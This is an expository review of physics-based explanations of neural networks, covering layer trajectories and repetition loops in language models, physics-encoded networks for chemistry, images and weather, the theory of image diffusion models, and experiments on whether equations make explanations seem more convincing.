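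### Paths through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights and 24 layers. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and recorded the state of each piece's last token, a list of 1,024 numbers, after every layer. The paths of these states through the layers formed a narrow bundle. Between any two layers, the cloud of states rotates and stretches as a whole, so they predicted each state at the later layer by applying that same rotation and stretching, and treated the remaining error as noise. Except in the early layers, the errors followed a bell curve with about the same width in every direction. Their variance was roughly 0.64 × e^(0.18t), where t is the predicted layer's number, so it grows by about 20 per cent per layer.

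Sarfati and colleagues describe this as a stochastic equation with few parameters, but that is true only of the noise, which has two. The drift needs a rotation and a set of stretching factors measured at every layer, and a single rotation in 1,024 dimensions has more than 500,000 free parameters. A separate test supports a more modest simplification, which keeps only 256 of the 1,024 directions at each layer. The model's next-token predictions then stayed close to the original ones.

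They also trained a linear classifier to tell predicted states from real ones. It was right 46 to 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule takes the directions and sizes of the cloud from the layer it predicts, so the predicted cloud has the right spread by construction. The comparison with an untrained GPT-2 is more informative. With random weights, the errors neither followed a bell curve nor grew at a steady rate, so the pattern comes from training. The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, although the last layer of Mistral and of both Llama 3.2 models did not fit.

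Sarfati and colleagues stress that a network's path for a given text is deterministic. They suggest that a text's meaning lies in how its path deviates from the common one. If they are right, the equation describes what all texts share and represents their content as noise.

A later experiment supports this suspicion. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) fitted a Langevin equation to Pythia-160M and tested it on tokens left out of the fit. Each path was the average state over all positions where a given token comes next, reduced to 16 numbers per layer. A rule with squares and products of these numbers accounted for a median of 83 per cent of the variance in the steps between layers, against 69 per cent for a linear rule. But when Quemy simulated whole paths with fresh noise at every layer, their spread halfway through the network was only 53 per cent of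 the real spread. When each simulated path instead used the rule's sequence of errors for one real token, the spread was 93 to 119 per cent of the real one at every layer but the last. The errors therefore contain something specific to each token that persists from layer to layer.

Quemy also tested whether the states move as if downhill on a landscape whose low points are the regions where most states lie. Image generators based on diffusion are designed so that the drift points towards such dense regions. In Pythia-160M, the drift pointed towards them for 48 per cent of the held-out tokens, compared with 49 per cent after shuffling and 100 per cent in artificial data built to follow the rule. A different landscape fits better, but 4 to 45 per cent of the predictable motion, depending on the layer, circulates, which purely downhill motion cannot do.

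### Paths through a chain of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, tracked the last layer's state from sentence to sentence while models reasoned step by step. They used eight open models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 2 70B, and about 40,000 transitions between sentences, excluding very small changes. Forty directions accounted for about half of the variance, so a description limited to them omits the other half.

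A single linear rule explained 51 per cent of the variance in the next state. Its errors fell into clusters, so Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a model with four regimes, each with its own linear drift and noise, and random switching between them. This model explained 68 per cent of the variance on reasoning chains left out of the fit. Each regime's drift has a 40 × 40 matrix and 40 offsets, so the model has 6,560 drift coefficients, plus those for noise and switching. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or putting together an answer.

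The coefficients depend heavily on the model. An equation fitted to Llama 2 70B on school mathematics explained 73 per cent of the variance on those problems and 65 per cent when the same model answered general questions. It explained 48 per cent for Mistral 7B on the mathematics problems. These results provide only weak support for a common law of reasoning.

The most useful prediction is whether a language model will end up affirming a false claim. Carson and Reisizadeh gave Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B prompts that nudged them towards such claims, and recorded about 3,000 chains of some 50 sentences each. A version with three regimes predicted the outcome with 88 per cent accuracy for Llama and 85 per cent for Gemma. A single linear rule and a small recurrent network did worse. Such a forecast could serve as a warning, but it doesn't identify what in the prompt led the model to affirm the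 claim.

Carson and Reisizadeh compare a change of regime to a particle hopping between valleys. They did not measure the depth of any valley or check how the hopping rate depends on depth, so this part of their account is an analogy.

### Escape from a well

Physicists call such a valley a potential well. A particle at the bottom rolls back after most knocks and gets out only after an unlikely run of knocks in the same direction. The Fokker-Planck equation gives the odds. If U(x) is the height of the landscape and the drift points downhill, the density settles to

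P ∝ e^(−U/D)

The density at the top of a barrier of height ΔU is therefore e^(−ΔU/D) times the density at the bottom. Few particles are at the top at any time, so few cross. The escape rate is proportional to the same factor. This is the Arrhenius law, named after the chemist who used it to describe how reactions speed up with temperature.

The landscape U = (x² − 1)²/4 has two wells separated by a barrier of height 0.25. When the noise strength D is 0.06, a particle takes about 290 units of time on average to cross from one well to the other. Halving D to 0.03 raises this to about 18,500.

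### Leaving a repetition loop

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase or sentence until they reach the length limit. To choose the next token, a model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program then picks each token with a probability proportional to e^(logit/T), where the temperature T is a setting that users can often change. If the token that continues the loop leads its only serious rival by a gap Δ, the chance of picking the rival is

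1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

With a gap of 4, this probability is about 1.8 per cent at temperature 1 and 0.03 per cent at temperature 0.5. If each cycle has one such exit, the loop lasts about 56 cycles on average at temperature 1 and about 3,000 at temperature 0.5.

When Δ is several times T, the chance of escaping the loop is almost exactly e^(−Δ/T). This is the Arrhenius law, with the logit gap as the barrier and the temperature as the noise. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) proves it for loops with any number of rivals and acknowledges that it follows almost directly from the sampling formula. The law would also hold for a network with random weights. The match with physics is incomplete because a particle has to climb the barrier gradually, whereas sampling leaves the loop in one step.

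The proof is part of Farid's survey of about 200 papers, which compares fifteen concepts from the physics of moving systems with what happens across a network's layers, during training and during text generation. The survey labels each correspondence as proved, measured or conjectured, with a question mark where Farid found no study. Escape from loops is labelled both proved and measured, but the idea that prompts divide into those that lead to loops and those that don't is only conjectured.

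"Proved" here means proved for a model of the system, which may leave out much of a trained network. The clustering of tokens on a sphere is proved in this sense. Farid checked it in GPT-2 by measuring how closely the tokens' directions align, where 1 means they all point the same way and a value near 0 means their directions cancel out. With random weights, this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

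### How the barrier grows

The sampling formula does not determine how large the gap is in a loop or how it changes, so both have to be measured. Farid ran GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on 40 short prompts each, generating 320 tokens per prompt and always choosing the top-scoring token. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. Because the text of a loop is fixed, the logits recorded in this single run are enough to calculate the exact chance of leaving it at any temperature.

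At low temperatures, the slope of the escape curve matched the measured gap to within about 7 per cent in GPT-2 and 6 per cent in Pythia-160M, taking the median over loops. This mostly confirms the arithmetic. The growth of the gap is the real finding. It was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second for all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid compared and for 35 of 37 in Pythia-160M. The medians for GPT-2, with the chance of leaving at the weakest point of the loop if there is only one rival, are:

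| Cycle | Smallest gap | Chance of leaving at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.07% |

Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the text the model reads, which makes the next repetition more likely. The gap grows and then levels off, typically at about 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. By then, the model's internal state and the logits it computes from that state barely change from one cycle to the next. A curve that levels off fitted the growth better than a straight line or a logarithm for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia-160M.

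The shape of this curve determines whether a loop can last forever. Farid proves that one could, at any temperature, if the gap grew by a fixed amount per cycle. If the gap levels off, every loop eventually ends, though possibly long after the text has reached its length limit. The temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving therefore depends on the number of cycles it must survive. In GPT-2, the median of this temperature fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

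The simplest version of the theory correctly predicts the form of this decline but gets the values wrong. It considers only one competing token per loop and overestimates the temperature by a median of 37 per cent in GPT-2, because at these temperatures many unlikely tokens together have a substantial chance of ending the loop. A curve of the predicted form fits well only with a barrier of 7.0, far above the measured gaps. A more flexible model, with three numbers per loop and one per network, usually comes within 9 to 25 per cent of the full calculation for 4 to 256 cycles.

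Larger models produced deeper wells. In four Pythia models trained on the same data, the final gap and the temperature needed for an even chance of leaving within 16 cycles both rose with size:

| Model | Final gap | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 0.64 |

This trend cannot be derived from the sampling formula. It is not known whether it continues in models with more than a billion weights.

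### Getting out is not enough

When Farid sampled freely from GPT-2, 68 per cent of the texts ended in a loop at temperature 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and at most 6 per cent at 0.7. Farid also counted texts as repetitive if they reused far more phrases than human writing does, and as incoherent if another language model assigned them a much lower probability than human writing. The share of texts that passed both tests was highest at temperature 0.8, where it reached 82 per cent, and was below 25 per cent at both 0.6 and 0.9. The escape law helps explain why texts fail at low temperatures, but there is no comparable law for the incoherence at high temperatures.

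The escape-rate calculation also doesn't cover every kind of repetition. Farid gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons before it answers. At temperature 0.2, no text looped exactly, but the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts reached the length limit. Without a fixed cycle, there is no fixed set of gaps from which to calculate an escape rate.

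The sternest test was to use the theory to improve GPT-2's output. Farid tried three controllers:

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop started cut looping at a base temperature of 0.3 from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts remained repetitive.
- Deleting the text back to the start of the loop and sampling again removed every exact loop at temperature 0.5, but 91 per cent of the texts remained repetitive.
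- Adjusting the temperature continuously, in response to repetition and surprise, produced between 21 and 83 per cent coherent texts, depending on the settings.

None of the controllers clearly beat a constant temperature of 0.8. Farid argues that they change the noise, while the text already written is what traps the model. The second result complicates this explanation because deleting the loop also removes the repeated copies, so the remaining repetition must come from the earlier text or the low temperature itself. Farid proposes editing the model's stored record of the text or its internal state instead.

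The escape law explains how the length of a loop depends on temperature. It correctly predicts the effect of a temperature change using the logit gap, which anyone can read off the network's output. This makes it a more faithful explanation than the fitted paths, but of a narrower question. If GPT-2 keeps repeating a sentence about the weather, we can estimate how long it will go on, but any other sentence with the same gaps would give the same estimate. To learn why the model repeats this one, we have to explain the gaps, which the whole network computes. One candidate mechanism is the induction head, an attention circuit that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers could switch off such circuits in the middle of a loop and check whether the gap stops growing.

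## Networks built from a physical equation

Succi and his co-workers searched for an equation among the random-looking weights of PINNs. That search is unnecessary when designers write a physical equation into a network's code, but the equation may account for only part of the network. In some designs it accounts for nearly every number that training adjusts, while in others it fixes only the general structure of each layer, and training sets millions of weights within that structure.

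### Reading an equation back from the weights

Rao, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Encoding physics to learn reaction-diffusion processes*, built a network called PeRCNN that learns how substances react and spread from a few coarse, noisy snapshots. One of their test cases is the Gray-Scott model, in which a substance v consumes a substance u to make more of itself:

∂u/∂t = D₁ ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)
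∂v/∂t = D₂ ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The term uv² is the rate of the reaction, F is the rate at which fresh u flows in, and F + k is the rate at which v disappears.

PeRCNN stores both concentrations, u and v, at every grid point and repeatedly applies the same Euler step. Each step has two branches. One applies a fixed diffusion stencil, and training can change only the coefficient in front of it. The other computes the reaction by forming weighted sums of u, v and a constant, multiplying three such sums together, and adding up several of these products. This branch has no activation function, so its output is always a polynomial in u and v, and a computer algebra program can turn the trained weights into an ordinary formula.

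Rao and colleagues did this for a three-dimensional Gray-Scott system after training on 21 snapshots with 10 per cent noise:

| Term | True coefficient | Learned coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of u | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Diffusion of v | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| uv² in the equation for u | −1 | −0.2 |
| uv² in the equation for v | 1 | 0.54 |

The diffusion coefficients are roughly right, but the reaction coefficients are far off, and the formula contains 15 terms that the true equations lack, such as −0.11uv. The network still made good predictions far beyond the period covered by the snapshots and from new starting conditions.

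Both results are possible because different polynomials can nearly agree over a limited range of concentrations. At u = 1 and v = 0, the true reaction leaves u unchanged, and the learned one lowers it at a rate of only 0.0002. With both concentrations at 0.3, the true rate of decrease is 0.0095 and the learned rate is 0.0082. The network computes exactly the polynomial in the formula, but that polynomial describes the chemistry less accurately, since its term −0.11uv doesn't correspond to a real reaction.

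To recover the chemistry, the researchers add a step that they also describe in Rao, Ren and colleagues (2022), *Discovering Nonlinear PDEs from Scarce Data with Physics-encoded Learning*. They use the trained network to fill in the missing data, search for an equation with as few terms as possible, and then retrain only the coefficients of the terms that remain. For a two-dimensional Gray-Scott system, this worked much better:

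| Coefficient | True | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of u (× 10⁻⁵) | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Diffusion of v (× 10⁻⁶) | 5.0 | 5.01 | 5.04 | 5.44 |
| uv² in the equation for u | −1 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| uv² in the equation for v | 1 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

At 10 per cent noise, the method also replaced the true term −0.04u with a false one, −0.086u³.

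A second example, Burgers' equation in two dimensions, shows why it helps to multiply out such formulas. From noise-free data, PeRCNN learned a diffusion coefficient of 0.0051, where the true value is 0.005. Rao and colleagues describe the leftover terms as minor, with coefficients close to zero. But when multiplied out, their formula also includes transport at a constant speed of about 0.16 along each axis, which is not in Burgers' equation.

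In the Gray-Scott tests, the built-in structure did not reduce accuracy. PeRCNN had the fewest adjustable parameters of the networks compared, and it was the only one that made satisfactory long forecasts. However, the structure makes the network less flexible, because it requires a regular grid and suits polynomial equations. A reaction rate that involves division or an exponential would have to be approximated by a long polynomial, which would make the formula harder to read.

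### Trained filters for damaged photographs

In image restoration, the field is the brightness of a photograph. Diffusion removes noise but also blurs edges, so engineers have long looked for versions that smooth some differences in brightness and preserve others. In *On learning optimized reaction diffusion processes for effective image restoration*, Chen, Yu and Pock (2015) used training to choose those versions.

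Each layer applies a set of small filters that measure differences between nearby pixels. A trained curve, the influence function, determines how much to reduce each difference. Suppose the function returns a fifth of any difference below 0.3 and zero for anything larger. Two neighbouring pixels at 0.5 and 0.6 move to 0.52 and 0.58, while pixels at 0.1 and 0.9 stay where they are, so the layer reduces noise but preserves the edge. If the function returned a negative number, the difference would grow, which is diffusion in reverse. A reaction term pulls the result back towards the damaged photograph, which keeps the layers from smoothing away its content. For blurred photographs, according to *Fast and Accurate Poisson Denoising with Optimized Nonlinear Diffusion* (2015), this term first blurs the current result and then compares it with the photograph.

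After training, many of the filters were recognisable as derivatives, measuring slopes, curvatures and higher-order changes in several directions. Some of the influence functions included reverse diffusion. The networks achieved the best results reported at the time for removing noise and blocky JPEG compression artefacts, and ran much faster than competing methods. *Trainable Nonlinear Reaction Diffusion* (Chen and Pock, 2015) developed the design into a general framework for image restoration.

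Anyone can plot these filters and curves and work out what a layer will do to a faint scratch or a sharp edge. This is a good explanation for this task because restoring a pixel depends mostly on its surroundings and does not require recognising what the photograph shows.

### What an exact solution predicts

In *Image segmentation with traveling waves in an exactly solvable recurrent neural network*, Liboni, Budzinski and colleagues (2023) built a network whose activity is given by a formula. The network segments images by sorting pixels according to the object they belong to. It has one node per pixel, and each node's state is a complex number, which we can picture as a clock hand with a length and an angle. The brighter the pixel, the faster its hand turns. Each node influences nearby nodes more strongly than distant ones.

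If x is the list of all the states, one step of the network is

new x = B x

where the table B holds the connection weights, with the brightness of each pixel added on the diagonal. Because there is no activation function, the state after k steps is B multiplied by itself k times and applied to the starting state. We can also use the modes of B to calculate the state at step 1,000 without running the steps before it.

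Two nodes are enough to show what this makes possible. Let each act on the other with weight c, give both the same positive weight on themselves, and let their brightness entries in B differ by d. In the long run, the hand of the darker pixel trails the other by a fixed angle θ, where

sin θ = d / 2c

as long as d is no larger than 2c. For c = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the angle is 30 degrees. Pixels of equal brightness end up pointing the same way, and a difference of 0.2 or more produces a right angle. Doubling c reduces the 30 degrees to about 14. We can therefore predict the effect of changing a pixel or a connection before running the network, whereas a fitted description would need new data.

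The full method has two layers. In the first, the background pixels settle at one angle and the object pixels at another. The program then disconnects the background. The second layer has weaker and shorter connections, and a different wave travels over each object there. A standard clustering program then groups the pixels whose angles changed in similar ways.

This method correctly assigned 93 per cent of pixels in 1,000 images of two simple shapes and 86 per cent in 1,000 images of three, results comparable to those of earlier methods. With the same weights, the network also segmented five natural images, including one of ten coins and another of a bear. Liboni and colleagues note that the right weights depend on the size of the objects.

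The exact solution predicts the waves but not whether pixels that share a wave belong to one object, so the researchers had to measure that. The solution also suggests that the method will struggle with objects like a black-and-white cow, which the network would probably split into patches because it responds only to brightness and distance.

### Equation-shaped parts in image classifiers

Recognising the cow takes more than grouping its pixels, so designers of image classifiers give the reaction term much more freedom. Each layer of a network design from *Low-Cost Parameterizations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) combines a trained reaction with an implicit diffusion step. An explicit step multiplies each pattern in the image by 1 − a, where a is larger for finer patterns, whereas an implicit step divides it by 1 + a. On the rod with r at 0.6, a is 2.4 for values that alternate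 from point to point. The explicit step multiplies this pattern by −1.4, so it grows and changes sign, while the implicit step shrinks it to 29 per cent of its size. Implicit diffusion is stable for steps of any length. It also lets every pixel affect every other within a single layer, though the effect fades with distance.

Zakariaei's thesis uses the same combination and treats the trained parameters as physical coefficients. The diffusion coefficient is fairly easy to interpret this way, since it determines how far a pattern spreads across the image. The reaction is harder to interpret. In a related network from *Advection Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zakariaei, Rout and colleagues, 2024), the reaction is a standard two-layer network that processes all the channels at each pixel. With 256 channels throughout and one diffusion coefficient per channel, diffusion would have 256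 parameters and the reaction about 131,000. Learned reaction terms in graph networks are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Zakariaei, Rout and colleagues also point out that, where diffusion is weak, designers can merge it with the reaction into a single 3×3 convolution, which makes the network very similar to a classical residual network. If the two are that similar, calling one of them reaction-diffusion can't make it much easier to interpret.

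The thesis emphasises stability, robustness to noise and unfamiliar data, and sharper long-range forecasts. The stability follows from the mathematics of the implicit step. None of these benefits shows whether the coefficients explain a classification. Researchers could test this by predicting which images the network will misclassify if they raise one channel's diffusion coefficient, then raising it and checking the prediction.

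### A weather model that learned to move air

The atmosphere transports, mixes and transforms what it contains, so a weather model is a better candidate for this kind of design. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) presents PARADIS, a global weather model whose layers perform advection, diffusion and reaction in turn. For advection, the network estimates a velocity at each grid point, traces the path backwards and takes the value from where the path began. With a wind of 20 metres per second and a forecast step of six hours, that would be 432 kilometres upwind. However, the network moves combinations of weather variables that it learned in training, rather than temperature or humidity directly, and it also learned the velocities.

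In a preliminary test, an advection layer with 20 adjustable numbers could move a smooth blob long distances around the globe. Conventional networks with about 45,000 failed once the distance exceeded the range over which their layers pass information. The full model has 63 million adjustable numbers:

| Part of PARADIS | Adjustable numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advection | 21.9 million | 34.6% |
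| Diffusion | 9.8 million | 15.5% |
| Reaction | 29.7 million | 46.8% |
| Input and output | 1.9 million | 3.1% |

Only about 205,000 of the numbers in the diffusion part combine neighbouring grid points. Most of the others mix different quantities at the same point, so they are part of a reaction in the usual sense. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion and reaction are "not intended to correspond one-to-one" with the formulas that conventional weather models use for individual processes.

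They tested each part's contribution by retraining the model without it at a lower resolution. Without advection, errors grew much faster for every variable they examined, so the rest of the network cannot easily replace what advection does. Removing diffusion or reaction made little difference, even though the reaction part contains nearly half of the model's parameters. The small effect of removing reaction is harder to interpret, because the diffusion part also mixes quantities at each point and may have partly compensated for its absence.

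Pereira and colleagues also checked whether the learned velocities make physical sense. The fastest waves that matter for weather travel at about 50 metres per second, or 1,080 kilometres in six hours, so the model should gather information from a circle of about that radius, shifted upwind. For one arbitrary place and date, most of the points it used lay in such a region, and maps of its average learned speed resembled maps of the real wind. This visual comparison is encouraging, but a stronger test would be to turn the learned velocities around a storm by 20 degrees and see whether the forecast storm changes course accordingly.

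The physical structure did not make short forecasts less accurate. The table gives the typical error for 2020 in geopotential, a measure of the height of a pressure surface, at roughly 5.5 kilometres above sea level. GraphCast and Baguan are competing AI models, and HRES is a conventional physics-based model from the European weather centre:

| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
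| PARADIS | 38.6 | 272 | 748 |
| GraphCast | 41.2 | 276 | 734 |
| Baguan | 43.0 | 275 | 628 |
| HRES | 48.6 | 308 | 805 |

At ten days, the error of PARADIS is 19 per cent higher than Baguan's. Part of this gap arises because Baguan's later forecasts are smoother than real weather, and a blurred storm in the wrong place adds less to the average error than a sharp one. PARADIS keeps more of the fine detail. It also predicted the paths of 91 tropical cyclones well, but HRES was considerably better at predicting their strength, which depends more on local processes than on transport.

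Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *From Basis to Basis*. They attribute "intrinsic interpretability" to a network that represents a flow as a collection of bell-shaped particles, each with a position, a size and a weight. The network had the lowest error of 11 models on seven of eight benchmarks. To illustrate the claim, the researchers draw the particles over the flow. These pictures show how the network encodes its input, but the prediction comes from trained attention between groups of particles. To explain that step, we would have to predict how the forecast changes when we move or delete a particle.

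### Image generators and the reverse of diffusion

Programs such as Stable Diffusion, which generate images from noise, are the hardest case. They are called diffusion models because of how researchers prepare the training data. They take an image and mix it with random noise:

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise

As α falls from 1 to 0, the image fades until only noise remains. The process combines a steady drift towards zero with random changes, so a Fokker-Planck equation describes it exactly, whatever the images show.

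To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise and runs the diffusion process backwards. Diffusion makes different starting states look alike, so a large neural network has to supply the missing information. At every step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. This amounts to estimating the clean image. The estimate acts as the drift in the reverse process and contains everything the model has learned about images.

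For any finite set of training images, mathematicians can write down the best possible guess. Suppose there are only two images, each a single pixel, with the values −1 and 1. The best guess for a noisy value x is

tanh(√α x / (1 − α))

A noisy value of 0.3 gives a guess of 0.4 at α = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at α = 0.99. The process always ends at one of the two training images. The same is true with a million photographs, so a network that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real generators produce new images, so an explanation of their output has to account for how they differ from a perfectly trained network.

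### When the outcome is decided

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) assumes the ideal score and calculates when two transitions occur in the reverse process. The state is little more than noise at first. At the first transition, called speciation, the process settles on a broad class of image. At the second, called collapse, it settles on one training image.

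The time of speciation depends on the strongest pattern of variation in the data. If that pattern has variance Λ, the noise hides it until αΛ reaches about 1. For Λ = 100, the class is determined when α is about 0.01 and the image is at a tenth of its full strength. Collapse depends on the entropy of the noisy data, which measures how widely the data are spread.

To test the prediction for collapse on real photographs, Biroli and colleagues copied half-finished images, let the copies continue separately and recorded how often both ended at the same training image. They also found that the number of training images needed to avoid collapse grows exponentially with image size. Even if each additional pixel value required only 1 per cent more images, a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels would need about 19 trillion times as many as a picture with a single value. Real generators are trained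 on far fewer images, so those that don't copy their training images must avoid it because their score is imperfect. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases, with the same criteria, for data that can take only separate values, such as on and off.

These results explain when a decision happens and correctly relate its timing to the statistics of the data. They don't predict what a real generator will produce, because they leave out how its score differs from the ideal one.

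### Predicting individual images

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) predicts the images that these models generate. A convolutional network adjusts each pixel using only the patch of the image around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere, so it has little information about where a pixel lies. Kamb and Ganguli calculate the best score possible under these two limits. Their formula compares the patch around each pixel with all the patches in the training images and moves the pixel towards the centres of the patches that match best.

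The result is a mosaic of patches from different training images. If the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and the patches are three pixels wide, every pixel must have the majority colour of its patch. A vast number of new images satisfy this rule.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the images pixel by pixel. They used small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median agreement ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. The formula needs no training, but the researchers have to measure one quantity in the trained network, the patch size at each stage. The patch shrinks as the image takes shape, to less than about five pixels.

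This shrinking explains a well-known fault of image generators. Some of the trained networks drew trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise. In the late stages, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing constrains the total number of legs or sleeves. Widening the patches could test this explanation.

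The theory fits less well when a network includes attention, which connects distant parts of the image. For one such network, the theory's median agreement with the network over 100 images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score. Attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of how this happens to future work.

### Where the patches come from

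*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) challenges this account of why generators work locally, attributing the locality to the training images rather than the convolutions. In most photographs, nearby pixels have similar values and distant ones are only weakly related, so any good denoiser will rely mainly on nearby pixels.

Their argument starts with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only forms weighted sums of pixels. It splits an image into the main patterns of variation in the data and keeps a share of each:

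share kept = variance of the pattern / (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise)

With a noise variance of 1, the filter keeps 90 per cent of a pattern with variance 9, but only 9 per cent of one with variance 0.1. In ordinary photographs, the strong patterns are broad and smooth, so keeping them amounts to averaging nearby pixels. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* uses the same filter to connect the starting noise directly to the final image. In the simplest version, the amount of a pattern in the final image equals its amount in the noise times the pattern's standard deviation. A pattern with variance 9 has a standard deviation of 3, so 0.5 in the noise becomes 1.5 in the image.

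The two explanations make different predictions for portraits. If all the photographs show centred faces, the two eyes vary together, so a pixel in one eye should depend on pixels in the other. Lukoianov and colleagues found this dependence in networks trained on such portraits, whereas networks trained on varied small photographs relied on compact patches. The simple Wiener filter also matched a trained network more closely than earlier formulas based on corrections to the ideal score did, including Kamb and Ganguli's. Combining the two approaches, with patches calculated from the data rather than measured in the network, gave the closest match.

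*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* notes that generators with different designs tend to produce similar images when they share training data, which is further evidence for the influence of the data. But the design still matters. In Kamb and Ganguli's tests on faces, a type of network that could use at most 17 by 17 pixels at a time produced less well structured faces than a network that could use the whole image. The data largely determine which pixels a network uses, within the limits set by its design.

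Lukoianov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They imperceptibly edited the training images so that chosen pixels far apart varied together. Networks trained on the edited images relied on those distant pixels, in whatever pattern the researchers had built in.

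## Whether physical explanations help people understand

Kamb and Ganguli's formula correctly predicts that some image generators will draw trousers with three legs, but a fashion designer who reads it may still not know which pictures to check. An explanation of a network can be true without helping anyone, and readers can also be satisfied with a false one. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to test it on the people who will use it.

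An explanation might help someone predict what a network will do, correct its mistakes, or trust it only when it is reliable. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), studies with non-experts typically measure how well people perform a task, whether their trust matches the system's reliability, or how much they say they understand and trust it. Asking people whether they understand is easiest, but their answers are a poor guide to the other two measures.

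### Who is familiar with diffusion

A physicist who hears that a network diffuses information can use the diffusion equation to reason about how fast the information spreads. A doctor knows that diffusion carries oxygen from the lungs into the blood, and probably thinks of it as a rule that substances move from high to low concentration. The doctor can infer from this rule that differences in the network will fade, but not how fast. A loan applicant may think only of a smell filling a room.

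Knowing physics makes these analogies easier to use, but it also gives readers more assumptions that they may wrongly apply to neural networks. For example, the total heat in an insulated rod stays constant, but ordinary attention doesn't conserve the total of the values it averages. In the heat equation, a change at one point immediately affects every other point, if only slightly, whereas in a typical graph network a change at one node spreads one edge per layer.

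### Irrelevant equations and irrelevant science

An equation can impress readers even when it means nothing. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. This is a small effect, about a fifth of the standard deviation, and it varied with the participants' training:

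| Field of degree | Participants | Points gained from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The gain was statistically significant only in the last two groups. The medical group is too small to show how doctors react, since its true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about −6 to 12. Experience of reading research did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports. Eriksson suspects that a lack of mathematical skill makes people less critical, but did not test this directly.

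Physical explanations of networks also borrow from a more basic science, and this in itself may make them appealing. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor gave 147 online workers and 112 students explanations of findings from six sciences. For half of the participants, the explanations included irrelevant information from a more basic level. One of these findings was that male lizards bob their heads more when other males are near. In a bad explanation, the only reason given was that this behaviour is common in the mating season, and the irrelevant addition was a sentence about testosterone.

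On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations with such additions averaged 1.26 and those without 1.04. The quality of the explanation mattered far more, as good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. When Hopkins and colleagues analysed each science separately, the effect of the additions was statistically significant only in psychology, and in social science they lowered the ratings. Among the online workers, the additions raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.47 points and of good ones by only 0.09.

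Later attempts to reproduce this result have failed. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect in three online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They suggest that it may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists another failed attempt under *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That attempt is weaker evidence because it also failed to find a significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, which was the strongest effect in the original study.

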